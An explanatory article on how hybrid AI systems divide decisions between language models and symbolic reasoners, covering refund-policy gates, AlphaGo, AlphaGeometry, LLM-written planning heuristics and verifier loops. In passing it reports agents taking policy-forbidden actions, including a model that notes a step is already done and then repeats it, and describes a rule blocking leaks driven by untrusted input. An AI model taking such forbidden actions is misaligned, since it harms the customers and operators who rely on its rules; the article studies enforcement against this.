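# Who decides in hybrid AI: dividing control between symbolic reasoners and neural networks

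## What a symbolic reasoner and a neural network each decide

A hybrid AI system, or neurosymbolic system, combines a neural network with a symbolic reasoner. The neural network is today usually a large language model, trained on a great deal of text to produce more. The symbolic reasoner, such as a logic solver, planner, proof checker or rule engine, applies fixed rules to explicit symbols. Engineers combine the two because they fail in different cases. Since the two will sometimes disagree and the system can act on only one answer, engineers also have to divide authority between them.

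### The two components

*Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a tutorial on solvers and language models, gives a small example of symbolic reasoning in which a solver finds the shortest round trip from Vienna through Austria's nine provincial capitals. The solver receives a table of distances, a constraint that the tour visits each city once, and an instruction to minimize the total distance. It returns a route of 1,564 km and a flag marking the route as optimal. The flag is the valuable part of the output because it shows that the solver has ruled out a shorter trip among all 40,320 possible orders of the other eight cities.

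Modern solvers for propositional logic, where every variable is either true or false, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. But someone has to write the constraints first. Szeider gives the example of a fair timetable, which anyone can ask for, though almost nobody can write the constraints that define "fair". Even correct constraints may take far too long to solve if a non-expert wrote them.

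Symbolic systems met the same problem in law decades ago. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) describes how a group at Imperial College turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. Critics objected that fixed rules handle legal terms badly because the terms are vague and depend on context, and that translating experts' knowledge into a programming language takes a lot of their time.

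A neural component is a trained network whose output is a learned estimate. Examples include image classifiers, the learned policies in game programs, and a language model that answers an airline's customers. If a customer writes "something's come up with my mum, can I get my money back for Thursday?", the language model can produce a refund request for the Thursday booking, even though nobody wrote a rule for that sentence.

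The same kind of model can get a simple calculation wrong. In *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, Winikoff examined recorded runs of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays an airline's agent and another plays the customer. In one run, the customer wanted to cancel a booking made more than 24 but less than 48 hours earlier. The agent, Alibaba's Qwen3, treated the booking as less than 24 hours old because it had looked at the date and not the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same mistake. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones presumably make such simple mistakes less often. But a model states a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, without flagging the error.

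In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) traces the difference to how each component compresses its input. A symbolic system maps everything onto a vocabulary that someone defined in advance, so its categories have sharp boundaries. A network maps its input onto patterns from training and handles new cases by interpolating between old ones. Interpolation works well for judging whether two words are near-synonyms, because similarity comes in degrees, but poorly for checking formal syntax, where one missing bracket makes a program invalid.

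Some symbolic reasoners can both propose an answer and verify it. The Austrian solver, for example, proposed the route and proved it optimal in the same run. A rule engine that holds only a refund policy can approve or reject a refund but can't propose one. People often summarize the division between neural networks and symbolic reasoners as if every symbolic reasoner had this limit. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for company software, a probabilistic engine proposes answers it cannot prove, and a rules engine verifies them but cannot propose its own.

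### What soundness and completeness cover

A symbolic reasoner can guarantee soundness, completeness, or both. A sound reasoner never accepts or derives anything wrong, and a complete one finds a solution whenever one exists. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, because a checker that rejects everything is sound.

In practice, too, a solver can be sound without being complete. Szeider describes "streamliners", extra constraints that a language model guesses to shrink a solver's search. Any solution the solver finds under these constraints also solves the original problem, so the solver stays sound. But it is no longer complete, because the constraints may rule out every solution and lead it to report that none exists. Running the solver on the original problem in parallel fixes this.

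Both properties hold relative to a formal statement, and this is the qualification that people most often drop. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, check an AI agent's actions against rules in Datalog, a simple logic language from database research. One of their rules blocks leaks:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
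```

The rule blocks action *a* if it sends something outside, was influenced by untrusted input, and carries sensitive data. Datalog evaluation always finishes and gives the same verdict on the same facts. But Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If nobody labeled a payroll file as sensitive, `HasSecret` comes out false, the rule does not fire, and the email may well be sent even though the rule engine has made no error. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the policy matches what the user meant and the facts match what happened.

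A proof of correctness is only as good as the formal statement it proves, so it matters who wrote that statement.

### Five decision rights

A decision right is the power to settle one kind of choice in a system. Hybrid systems have five that matter:

1. Stating the formal problem: which rules, facts and goal the symbolic reasoner will work from.
2. Proposing candidates, such as a move in a game, a line of a proof, a plan or a refund.
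3. Picking the next step, meaning which component runs next and on what.
4. Accepting or rejecting a candidate.
5. Stopping with a final answer, which includes giving up or passing the case to a human.

Writers on hybrid systems tend to ask a single question instead, who is in control, and their answers differ. Winikoff distinguishes systems with the language model on top, systems with the symbolic module on top, and systems where the two are peers. For the airline, Winikoff recommends putting the language model on top as the driver, with a policy check whenever it is about to act. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* describes much the same layout, in which every intention of a reasoning model must pass a policy engine before it becomes an act, but it says the policy engine "decides". In both descriptions, the language model picks the next step and the policy engine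 accepts or rejects it. They differ only in which of these roles they treat as control.

*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, classes the neural networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as subordinate to a symbolic tree search. The search does pick each step, but one network recommends moves to examine and another scores the resulting positions, so where the search spends its time depends heavily on what the networks learned.

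In a symbolic-led design, symbolic code picks the next step and calls the neural component for parts of the work. In a neural-led design, the neural component picks the next step and may call symbolic tools. These terms describe only which component picks the next step, not who accepts the result.

### One refund request, three designs

A customer books a flight at nine on Tuesday morning and asks for a refund at three on Wednesday afternoon, 30 hours later. The airline allows refunds within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline itself cancels. It hasn't cancelled, so the right answer is no. (The rule is a trimmed version of the cancellation policy in τ²-bench, which also makes room for business-class tickets and for reasons that travel insurance covers.) In Datalog style it takes two lines:

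```
may_refund(B) :- hours_since_booking(B, H), H <= 24.
may_refund(B) :- cancelled_by_airline(B).
```

The airline's staff wrote the rule, whichever design the airline uses. The other rights move around.

Suppose first that a rule engine runs the dialogue. Its script calls the language model to sort the customer's message into one of the request types the script covers. Then the script fetches the booking time, computes 30 hours, checks the flight database for a cancellation, and sends a refusal. The model plays no part in the refund decision. Von Cossel tests Rulemapping, a legal system with this structure, in which an expert draws a statute as a tree of yes/no questions. The expert chooses whether a language model or ordinary code answers each question, and code handles deadlines that follow from dates.

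The model still holds a small part of the first right, because the engine treats its reading of the message as a fact. Suppose a customer complains that the airline "basically cancelled" a flight by moving it six hours, and the engine relies on the model's reading of that message, not the database, to determine whether the flight was cancelled. If the model generously counts the change as a cancellation, the engine will approve the refund while applying every rule correctly.

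In the second design, the model acts and a rule can block its actions. The model runs the conversation, looks up the booking and requests the refund through a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding program, or harness, carries out. The harness first passes the call to a gate, a symbolic check on an action the model has already chosen. The gate computes 30 hours and blocks the refund. If the model has repeated Qwen3's mistake about the date, the mistake wastes one turn of conversation.

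Like other monitors of its kind, the gate can refuse an action but can't force one. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) take this limit from older work on security monitors in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* If the customer had written after 20 hours and the model had wrongly turned them away, the gate would never have run.

Winikoff's error analysis gives some idea of how many failures a gate would miss, though the sample is tiny. Qwen3 failed 7 of the 50 runs shown. In two, it took an action that the policy forbids, which a gate would have stopped. In one, it failed to make a cancellation that the policy allows, and in two more it handed the customer to a human agent unnecessarily. A gate could not have prevented those three. In another, the model confused which unneeded flights to cancel, and in the last the benchmark's own answer key looks wrong. Winikoff concludes that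 a separate policy module would easily avoid the policy errors, but for the missed cancellation that is true only if the module can also tell the model what it should do.

A gate also needs the facts that its rules refer to. If the refund call contains only a booking number, the gate must look up the booking's age before it can compare it with 24 hours. *PolicyGuard* (2026) splits the benchmark's airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the dialogue or on an earlier database lookup, so a gate that receives only the call's arguments can't check them.

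The third design leaves the decision with the model, which may consult the rules. The rules can be written as prose in the model's prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces such a prompt for an airline agent, with instructions to deny requests that violate the policy and to get an explicit yes from the customer before changing a booking. The rules can also be in an engine that the model can query. If the model sends the correct booking details, the engine will report that the refund is not allowed, and the model will probably refuse it. But the model may not query the engine, may send the wrong number of hours, or may issue the refund despite getting the correct result.

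Zhang and colleagues recorded something very like that last possibility. They gave models procurement projects in which the agent must carry out each step once and may repeat it only if the user orders a redo. In one run the model wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then booked it again. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 completed 38% of the projects without an error when it had only the conversation. An always-accurate checklist in the prompt raised that to 55%, a direct instruction each turn to 84%, and a gate to 98%.

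The 98% figure hardly measures the model, because a dummy agent that books whatever the user mentions scores 99% behind the same gate. Letting the model reason before each turn also narrowed the gaps. On the airline benchmark itself, the gate had a smaller effect on the same model, raising its score from 39% of tasks to 54%, but enforcing the rules is still clearly different from showing them to the model.

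Neither the gate nor the advice controls the last right, the final answer to the customer. A wrong answer can be expensive too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that they could claim a reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket's issue. The airline's web page ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a language model or a script with an error in it. Either way, a gate on refunds would not have prevented the harm, which was done once the customer believed the message and bought the tickets.

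### Kautz's taxonomy, and a table by rights

The computer scientist Henry Kautz presented the best-known classification of hybrid systems in a 2020 lecture. It has six types, written in a notation that shows how the parts fit together. One type includes ordinary language models, which use a neural network to turn input words into output words. Two others describe how a network is made: in one, a symbolic program generates the training data, and in the other, symbolic rules shape the network's structure. In a fourth, Neuro | Symbolic, a network turns raw input into symbols and passes them to a reasoner. Logic-LM fits this type because, as *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) describes it, a language model translates a question into a symbolic language and a symbolic reasoner solves it.

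The remaining two use brackets. In Symbolic[Neuro], the symbolic program is on the outside and calls the network as a subroutine, as AlphaGo's search does. Neuro[Symbolic] puts symbolic reasoning inside the neural system. Loosely, this includes a language model that calls a solver partway through its work. Kautz's own interest has moved close to this. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which is about giving language models formal reasoning tools, lists Kautz's 2025 paper "Tools Are All You Need".

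The bracket notation shows which component sits inside which, but not which may overrule the other. Von Cossel correctly classifies both AlphaGo and Rulemapping as Symbolic[Neuro] by their nesting, but AlphaGo's networks propose moves and score positions, while Rulemapping's language model only answers yes or no. Similarly, although the gate and advice designs for refunds both have a language model on the outside that can call a rule engine, only the gate stops a mistaken refund.

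The table therefore sorts the common arrangements by who holds each right. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a finished candidate. A formalizer is a language model that translates a problem into a formal language for a solver. A mask is a symbolic filter that removes forbidden options before the neural component chooses. "Person" means whoever wrote the rules in advance, and AlphaGeometry is Google DeepMind's geometry prover. Szeider's motto for the field, "let the LLM propose, let the solver check", fits the verifier row exactly but hardly fits the formalizer row, where the solver does the proposing. The table shows each arrangement separately, though real systems often mix them.

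| Arrangement | States the formal problem | Proposes | Picks the next step | Accepts or rejects | Stops with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic search with neural suggestions (AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry) | Person | Network suggests, search code expands | Search code | Search code, in AlphaGo with the help of learned scores | Search code |
| Whole candidates and a verifier | Person, sometimes the model | Model | Harness, in a fixed loop | Verifier | Harness, on acceptance or when the budget runs out |
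| Formalizer and solver (Logic-LM) | Model | Solver | Fixed pipeline | Solver | Solver |
| Mask before the choice | Person | Neural component, from what the mask leaves | Neural component | Mask, in advance | Neural component |
| Gate after the choice (second refund design) | Person | Model | Model | Gate, for actions only | Model |
| Symbolic controller (first refund design, Rulemapping) | Person, with some facts from the model | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller |
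| Symbolic tools on request (third refund design) | Person for standing rules, model for each query | Model | Model | Model, with the tool's answer as advice | Model |

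## Symbolic search that asks a neural network for suggestions

In the first arrangement in the table, a search or deduction program runs the whole loop, and a neural network only ranks or suggests moves. The program applies the rules itself, so it never takes an illegal step. But a game of Go or a large planning problem has far more legal sequences than any computer can try, so the network's suggestions determine which ones the program tries first.

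### AlphaGo's selection rule

AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations by repeating one cycle many thousands of times. Each cycle starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge of the tree. AlphaGo estimates who is winning there and adds that estimate to the running average of every move on the path. When its time is up, it plays the move it visited most often.

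At each step down the tree, a rule called PUCT picks the move. *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) gives the form below for AlphaGo and its successors. Each move *a* in position *s* gets a score, and the search follows the highest:

```
score(a) = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))
```

- `Q(s,a)` is the average result of the visits to the move so far.
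- `P(s,a)` is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search.
- `N(s)` counts the visits to the position and `N(s,a)` the visits to the move. The fraction shrinks as the search visits the move and grows while it visits the alternatives.
- `c` sets how much this bonus weighs against the results. AlphaGo uses 5, which favors exploration more than earlier Go programs did, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

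Suppose a position has two moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, but A is the worse move. Every visit to A returns 0.3, and every visit to B returns 0.7. In this example, *c* is 1, the average of an untried move counts as 0, and the search visits A first.

| Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | A |
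| 4 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | A |
| 8 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.57 | B |
| 8 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | B |
| 8 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.75 | A |

Because of the prior, the search spends its first eight visits on A. By then A's bonus has shrunk and B's has grown enough for the search to try B, and B's good results keep the search there for the next 18 visits. If time ran out at that point, AlphaGo would play B.

The correction takes longer when the prior is more wrong. With equal priors, the search would first try B on the third visit. If B's prior were 0.02, the search would first try it on the 317th visit, and if the prior were 0, it would never try B.

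In AlphaGo, the search results that correct the policy network's prior depend partly on other learned networks. A value network scores each new position, and a fast rollout network plays the game out from there. If these networks make errors on the same positions as the policy network, more search may not help much.

PUCT also has weaker theoretical support than UCB1, the older rule it is based on. The UCB1 bonus grows with the square root of the logarithm of the total visits, while the PUCT bonus grows with the square root of the total visits. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) calls PUCT's choice heuristic.

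### AlphaGeometry

The rules of Go list every legal move, so the policy network only has to rank them. A proof in olympiad geometry often needs a point that the problem doesn't mention, and no list of candidates comes with the problem. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses a language model to suggest such points and leaves all the proving to a deduction engine. A person first writes the problem in a small formal language. Then:

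1. The engine applies its geometric rules and some algebra to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the goal is among the facts, the proof is finished.
2. If the goal is missing, the language model reads the problem and proposes one auxiliary construction, for instance a point *a* on the line *ef* such that *ab* = *cd*.
3. The engine adds the point to the figure and resumes deducing.
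4. If it gets stuck again, the model proposes another point on top of the first. A beam search keeps several promising sequences of constructions going until the engine succeeds or the budget runs out.

A schoolbook example is the proof that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. Once someone suggests the midpoint D of BC, the rest is routine, because triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides and so their corresponding angles are equal.

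The engine also made the model's training data. It took random diagrams, deduced everything it could, and traced each fact back to the points its proof needed (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). The model learns to suggest auxiliary constructions, which are the points that appear in the proof but not in the statement being proved.

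The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems. It solved 18 with hand-written rules for adding points and 25 with the language model, just below the average gold medalist's 25.9. Duan, Liang and colleagues later found that one of the 25 proofs is wrong because it assumes without proof that three points lie on a line (*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, 2025). The language model only adds points, so the error probably comes from a bug in the symbolic code, which was supposed to be sound.

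Chervonyi and colleagues formalized the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 as a larger set of 50 problems. AlphaGeometry2 raised the number of these solved from 27 (54%) to 42 (84%).

Much of the improvement came from people extending the formal language. The original language could express 33 of the 50 problems, and the new one can express 44, thanks to additions such as moving points and linear equations between lengths. AlphaGeometry had failed on only six of the 33 problems it could express, so at least nine of the fifteen extra solutions must be to problems that the original language could not express.

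On 25 problems that the engine can't solve without help, the time it takes to deduce everything fell from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. The engine can also handle two names for the same point. To prove that lines *a* and *b* meet on a circle, it can construct a point where *a* meets the circle, prove that this point also lies on *b*, and conclude that it is the point where *a* and *b* meet. The new engine alone solves only 16 of the 50 problems, compared with 14 for the old one. The speed matters mainly because it lets the engine test more suggestions.

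AlphaGeometry2 also replaces the language model with several models built on Google's Gemini, trained on about 300 million theorems instead of 100 million. Half of the new training proofs contain auxiliary points, up from 9%. Each model now receives as input three lists from the engine: facts the engine has proved, facts it could prove if the goal were true, and facts that merely hold in a numerical drawing. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

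These changes overlap, but a few measurements help separate their effects. With the new engine and a single search tree, a language model trained for only 250 steps solves 27 problems, as many as the whole original system. Full training raises that to 38, and adding the parallel searches raises it to 42. Chervonyi and colleagues report that, on the 26 problems that need extra points, the trained model's single most likely suggestion leads to only two solutions, and 32 varied suggestions without a search tree lead to nine.

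A single good suggestion can be enough for the symbolic engine to complete a proof. At the 2024 olympiad, where AlphaGeometry2 worked alongside Google DeepMind's general prover AlphaProof, one problem required proving a relation between two seemingly unrelated angles. The language model suggested adding a point that forms a right angle with two corners of the triangle. This created two pairs of similar triangles, and the engine finished the proof within 30 seconds, earning full marks.

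### The same scores without a network

Duan and colleagues built HAGeo, a system with no neural network. When its engine gets stuck, HAGeo searches a numerical drawing of the figure for points that seem too neat to be accidental, such as a place where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It also considers reflections, feet of perpendiculars and some purely random constructions. In each of up to 4,096 attempts, it picks among these at random for six rounds, then reruns the engine with the new points.

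HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems on an ordinary 64-core machine, more than the average gold medalist. An olympiad gold medalist checked the proofs by hand. With the same engine, adding points completely at random solved 25.

| Deduction engine | Source of extra points | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | None | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | Hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model | 25 (24 without the faulty proof) |
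| AlphaGeometry2 | None | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Language model, one search tree | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several models and search trees | 30 |
| HAGeo | None | 15 |
| HAGeo | Random | 25 |
| HAGeo | Numerical heuristic | 28 |

Only rows with the same engine give a fair test of whether the network's suggestions helped. With AlphaGeometry's engine, the language model clearly beat the hand-written rules, but those rules were crude. One of them adds the midpoint of AD whenever the figure contains the midpoints of AB and CD. HAGeo's engine runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and accepts coinciding points, which gave its random guesses an advantage over AlphaGeometry's language model. Running that language model with HAGeo's engine would settle the question, but Duan and colleagues ran it with AlphaGeometry's own engine.

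On a set of 409 problems that are harder on average, HAGeo solved 263, random points 204 and AlphaGeometry 177, with roughly equal numbers of engine runs. AlphaGeometry had to use a narrow beam of 16 to fit the time limit, which probably lowered its score. Users rated 43 of the problems between 5 and 6 on a seven-point difficulty scale. HAGeo solved five of these, while AlphaGeometry and random points solved two each.

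The network in this design reduces the amount of search needed, which matters less when the engine can test a guess in a second or two. Testing thousands of guesses can then replace the network's suggestions, at least on the easier problems. Better guesses matter more on the hard problems, but HAGeo got its guesses from a short list of rules that people wrote. The best evidence for the network is still AlphaGeometry2's rise from 27 to 38 out of 50 problems, because only the training changed, not the engine or the search. HAGeo has no score on those 50 problems for comparison.

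Geometry also suits this design unusually well. Ju and Dong (2026) point out in their survey *AI for Mathematics* that such systems depend on a specialized engine and large amounts of synthetic training data, so they may not transfer to other areas of mathematics without substantial changes.

### Planning heuristics that a language model writes once

AlphaGo and AlphaGeometry call their networks throughout the search. In planning, a language model can do its part before the search begins.

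A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. PDDL, the standard formal language for such problems, separates a domain, such as stacking blocks, from a task, which lists particular blocks and where they should end up. Most planners rely on a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions remain from a given state. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. One of the most common heuristics, FF, works in any domain. It solves a simplified task in which actions never undo anything, and uses the number of actions in that solution as its estimate.

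In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) have a language model write a heuristic for one domain as a Python function. The prompt contains the domain, two example tasks, sample heuristics for two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They send the same prompt 25 times, run the resulting functions on training tasks, and keep the one that solves the most. An ordinary planner then uses that function on every new task in the domain, with no further calls to the model. With DeepSeek R1, the model calls cost less than a dollar per domain.

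The functions can be very simple. R1's heuristic for stacking blocks adds one action for every misplaced block and two more for each block on top of it.

The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29. R1's heuristics solved 373 of the 720 test tasks in a slow teaching planner written in Python, while FF solved 243 in the same planner. Surprisingly, R1's heuristics also beat the best traditional heuristic in Fast Downward, a highly optimized C++ planner, which solved 324.

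Most of the lead over FF, however, comes from three of the eight domains. One is Spanner, where a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners that can each tighten only one nut. R1's function adds a large penalty when too few spanners are left, which steers the search away from states that can't lead to a solution. It solved 70 of 90 Spanner tasks, while FF solved 30. FF did better in Floortile, where it solved ten tasks and R1's function solved four.

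Language models can also write heuristics that work in any domain, as FF does. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had language models repeatedly rewrite C++ heuristics and kept the best versions. On eight domains not used in this process, their best heuristic solved more tasks than the strongest hand-made one.

In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) studied planning problems that involve numbers, such as fuel levels or amounts of money. Ten heuristics generated by GPT-4.1 together solved 247 of 360 tasks, while the best single standard heuristic solved 217. A combination of six standard heuristics solved 295, but other researchers had chosen those six for their performance on the same tasks.

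Choosing the best result afterwards also overstates how well the language models perform. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), two standard heuristics solve 83 and 86 problems within ten thousand search steps. The model-written heuristics solve 116 if the best combination of model and search algorithm is counted each time, but 91 if one model and one algorithm are fixed in advance for each domain.

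### What a bad suggestion can and cannot break

A bad heuristic can't make a planner return an invalid plan, because the search code generates every step from the domain's rules. For the same reason, a bad suggestion can't lead to an illegal move in Go or, apart from bugs like the one in AlphaGeometry, a false step in a geometry proof.

Completeness depends on how the search uses the suggestion. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) compares greedy best-first search with hill climbing. Best-first search keeps a list of every state it has generated but not yet explored, so it eventually finds a plan if one exists, however bad the heuristic. Hill climbing keeps no such list, moves only to a state with a better estimate, and fails if there is none.

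In one of their examples, block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. The first heuristic that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote estimates that four actions remain. The only possible actions are to lift block 1 or block 3, and the heuristic estimates that five actions would remain after either one. Hill climbing therefore gets stuck at the start, while best-first search explores one of the two resulting states.

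Pereira and colleagues search the training tasks for traps like this and send the first one they find back to the model, which writes a new heuristic. With the repaired heuristics, hill climbing solved 623 of 900 tasks on average. Best-first search solved 573 with heuristics from the older method of Corrêa and colleagues, and 298 with FF. Hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 test runs, though this rate is not guaranteed.

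Best-first search can lose its completeness too. Planners often discard states that the heuristic marks as hopeless, and if the heuristic is wrong, this may remove the only route to the goal. In numeric planning, the state space may be infinite, so bad estimates can lead the search down an endless branch. AlphaGeometry is incomplete to begin with, because its beam search drops suggestions and its engine lacks techniques that some problems need.

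Optimality is the easiest guarantee to lose. A* search returns a lowest-cost plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. R1's heuristic for stacking blocks can overestimate, so A* might return a needlessly long plan. Testing can't establish that a heuristic is admissible, because the property has to hold in every state of every task.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the model prove its heuristic admissible. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the heuristic and the proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and the Lean kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof. For a lift that carries passengers, the heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger on board, and one for each other floor the lift must still visit. No single action lowers this total by more than one, so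 the total can't exceed the number of actions still needed.

LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 tasks optimally, against 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. The proof covers only tasks that meet its assumptions, such as each block having at most one block directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches, and it rejected three of 1,170 test tasks.

None of these guarantees limits how long a search takes. Suppose every state allows ten actions and the shortest plan takes eight actions. A perfect heuristic guides the search directly through those eight steps, but a useless one may leave up to 100 million sequences to try. Corrêa and colleagues gave each task 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. With R1's heuristics, greedy best-first search left 347 of the 720 tasks unsolved within those limits, even though the algorithm is complete.

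A heuristic can even be worse than none. In one domain that Tuisov and colleagues tested, the planner has to buy goods at different markets. Breadth-first search, which uses no heuristic, solved one of 20 tasks, and search with a simple hand-written heuristic solved 16. Search with the first compiling heuristics from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none.

A proof of admissibility doesn't show that a heuristic is useful, because a heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but gives no guidance. LeanPlan therefore also tests each heuristic on the training tasks. A heuristic is accepted only if it solves at least as many tasks as Scorpion and explores fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

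## The language model writes whole candidates and a verifier accepts or rejects them

LeanPlan lets a language model write a heuristic but uses it only after a proof checker accepts the proof. A model can also write a whole plan, program or proof, which a verifier then accepts or rejects. If the verifier rejects a candidate, the harness prompts the model for another. The symbolic part only has to check answers, which is often much easier to program than finding them. To check a plan, a program simulates the actions in order, confirming that each one is possible when its turn comes, and then tests whether the goal holds.

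### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, gave this arrangement its best-known form:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the problem and the required output format.
2. The model writes a complete candidate plan.
3. If a critic needs the plan in another format, a language model translates it.
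4. A bank of critics checks the plan, each for its own kind of fault, such as an overspent budget or an impossible action.
5. If the plan fails, a controller merges the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
6. The loop ends when the critics approve a plan or the budget of rounds runs out.

The feedback can be a bare rejection, the first fault, a list of all the faults, or a suggested repair.

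Hard critics check correctness. For PDDL problems, the hard critic can be VAL, a standard program that validates plans. Style critics assess softer qualities, such as whether the plan suits the user's preferences, and may be language models. The loop can return a plan once every hard critic accepts it, so only hard critics can block a plan. Style critics influence the result through their feedback.

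Soundness comes entirely from the hard critics. However bad the model's candidates are, the loop won't return a plan that breaks a rule these critics check. Without a budget critic, though, it can return a trip that costs twice what the traveler has.

Completeness depends on the model, because the verifier can't approve a plan that the model never writes. Unlike best-first search, a model may keep proposing variations on the same bad idea. The loop also can't establish that a problem has no solution. It can only reject plans until the budget runs out, and models rarely recognize an unsolvable problem by themselves. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten unsolvable tasks in a test of four older models. In 32 of 360 attempts at these tasks, the models recognized that no plan existed.

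Kambhampati and colleagues concede that an ordinary planner can use orders of magnitude less computation on problems it can handle. They argue for the loop on problems that nobody can state fully in a planner's language, but for which people can write separate checks.

### Retries and false acceptances

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the verifier makes no mistakes, then *k* tries produce at least one correct answer with probability

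```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 10, the probability that at least one candidate is correct is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so a model that is wrong 19 times out of 20 can still be useful.

Now suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries at *p* = 0.05, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 9.5 of the wrong ones on average. About 84% of accepted answers (50 out of 59.5) are therefore correct. At *p* = 0.005, only 5 of the 1,000 tries are correct, while the verifier accepts almost 10 wrong ones, so only about 33% of accepted answers are correct. In general, with a false-acceptance rate *f*, the share is

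```
p / (p + f × (1 − p))
```

This formula doesn't include the number of tries. Extra tries make the loop more likely to return a candidate, but they don't make a returned candidate more likely to be correct.

| Success rate per try | Tries | Correct answer, perfect verifier | Correct answer, 1% false acceptance | Wrong answer, 1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 40% | 39% | 7% |
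| 0.005 | 10 | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.005 | 100 | 39% | 26% | 52% |

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 144 pairings of a model that solves problems with a model that verifies the answers. The share of accepted answers that were correct, measured in a single round, predicted how much resampling would help, and did so better for ten tries than for three. Rejecting a correct answer does less damage than accepting a wrong one, since the solver can usually produce another correct answer.

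Real tries are not independent in the way the first formula assumes. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 each puzzle repeatedly until a sound verifier accepted an answer. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, GPT-4 solved 5% of the puzzles in one try. It solved 28% within 15 tries and 42% within 25, while the formula predicts 54% and 72%.

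The main reason is that some problems are much harder than others. If a model solves half of the problems with probability 0.1 per try and never solves the other half, its average is still 0.05, but ten tries solve only 33% of the problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives an upper limit whenever difficulty varies. In one set of logs, they find that the success rate on each problem hardly changes between sessions, so almost all the correlation between tries comes from differences in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with more tries, but a benchmark's average failure rate falls more slowly, as a power law, because enough of its problems are very hard.

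Late acceptances are also less trustworthy because the easy problems leave the loop in the first few rounds, and the harder ones that remain are more like the 0.005 rows of the table. In LLM-Modulo, the tries also depend on each other because each new prompt contains an earlier failure, which can steer the model toward a correct plan or keep it close to a bad one.

### Travel plans, meetings and calendars

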